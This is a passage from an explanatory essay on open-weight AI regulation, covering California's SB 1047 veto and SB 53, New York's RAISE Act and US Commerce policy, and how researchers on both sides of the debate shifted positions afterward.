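In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that failed to. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law that relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

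SB 53 has no licensing regime and no special rule for open weights. But the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, including any promise in it not to release weights above a certain level of danger. That is a small sum for a company subject to the law's full duties, which apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. Because of this threshold, a start-up with a very capable open model has lighter duties than a large company with a similar one. This protects small developers, as Bommasani's group wanted, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

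New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports instead of licences.

The resulting laws are a compromise. Legislators accepted Seger's view that some duties must be enforceable, and the EU made risk assessment compulsory for the most capable open models. They did not adopt licensing, and their thresholds exempt most of the small developers that the Stanford brief wanted to protect. None of these laws gives developers the protection from liability that Eiras and colleagues asked for. A victim can still sue under ordinary law, and a court will have to decide what a careful developer would have done.

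In July 2024, after a consultation on open weights, the US Department of Commerce recommended monitoring the risks without restricting publication for the time being, a conclusion close to Kapoor's.

### What the authors have written since

Some authors from the two sides have moved closer to agreement. Seger and two of Kapoor's co-authors, Peter Henderson and Aviya Skowron, contributed to a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper that described an emerging consensus on open models.

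Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. It recommended transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and much of this reappeared in SB 53. The report also accepted that policymakers should look beyond harms that have already happened and use tests, modelling and historical experience. This position is closer to Seger's view of evidence than the 2023 brief was, but the report's recommendations still fall well short of licensing.

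Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have moved the other way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should make society more resilient instead of trying to limit who has powerful AI. They think such limits would be hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. Their 2024 paper with Bommasani had asked for better evidence before restrictions. The 2025 essay rejects nonproliferation as a general strategy, which brings them closer to Eiras's position. Their reasons mostly concern institutions and the spread of technology, so a new study of what one model can do would probably not change their minds.

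Seger has joined several of her former opponents on a technical agenda. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists her as an author alongside Bommasani, Henderson, Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, who all co-wrote the Kapoor paper. The new paper sets out 16 unsolved problems, from filtering training data to tracking how people use models after release. One aim is to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which could let developers publish some models that Seger's 2023 argument would have had them withhold.
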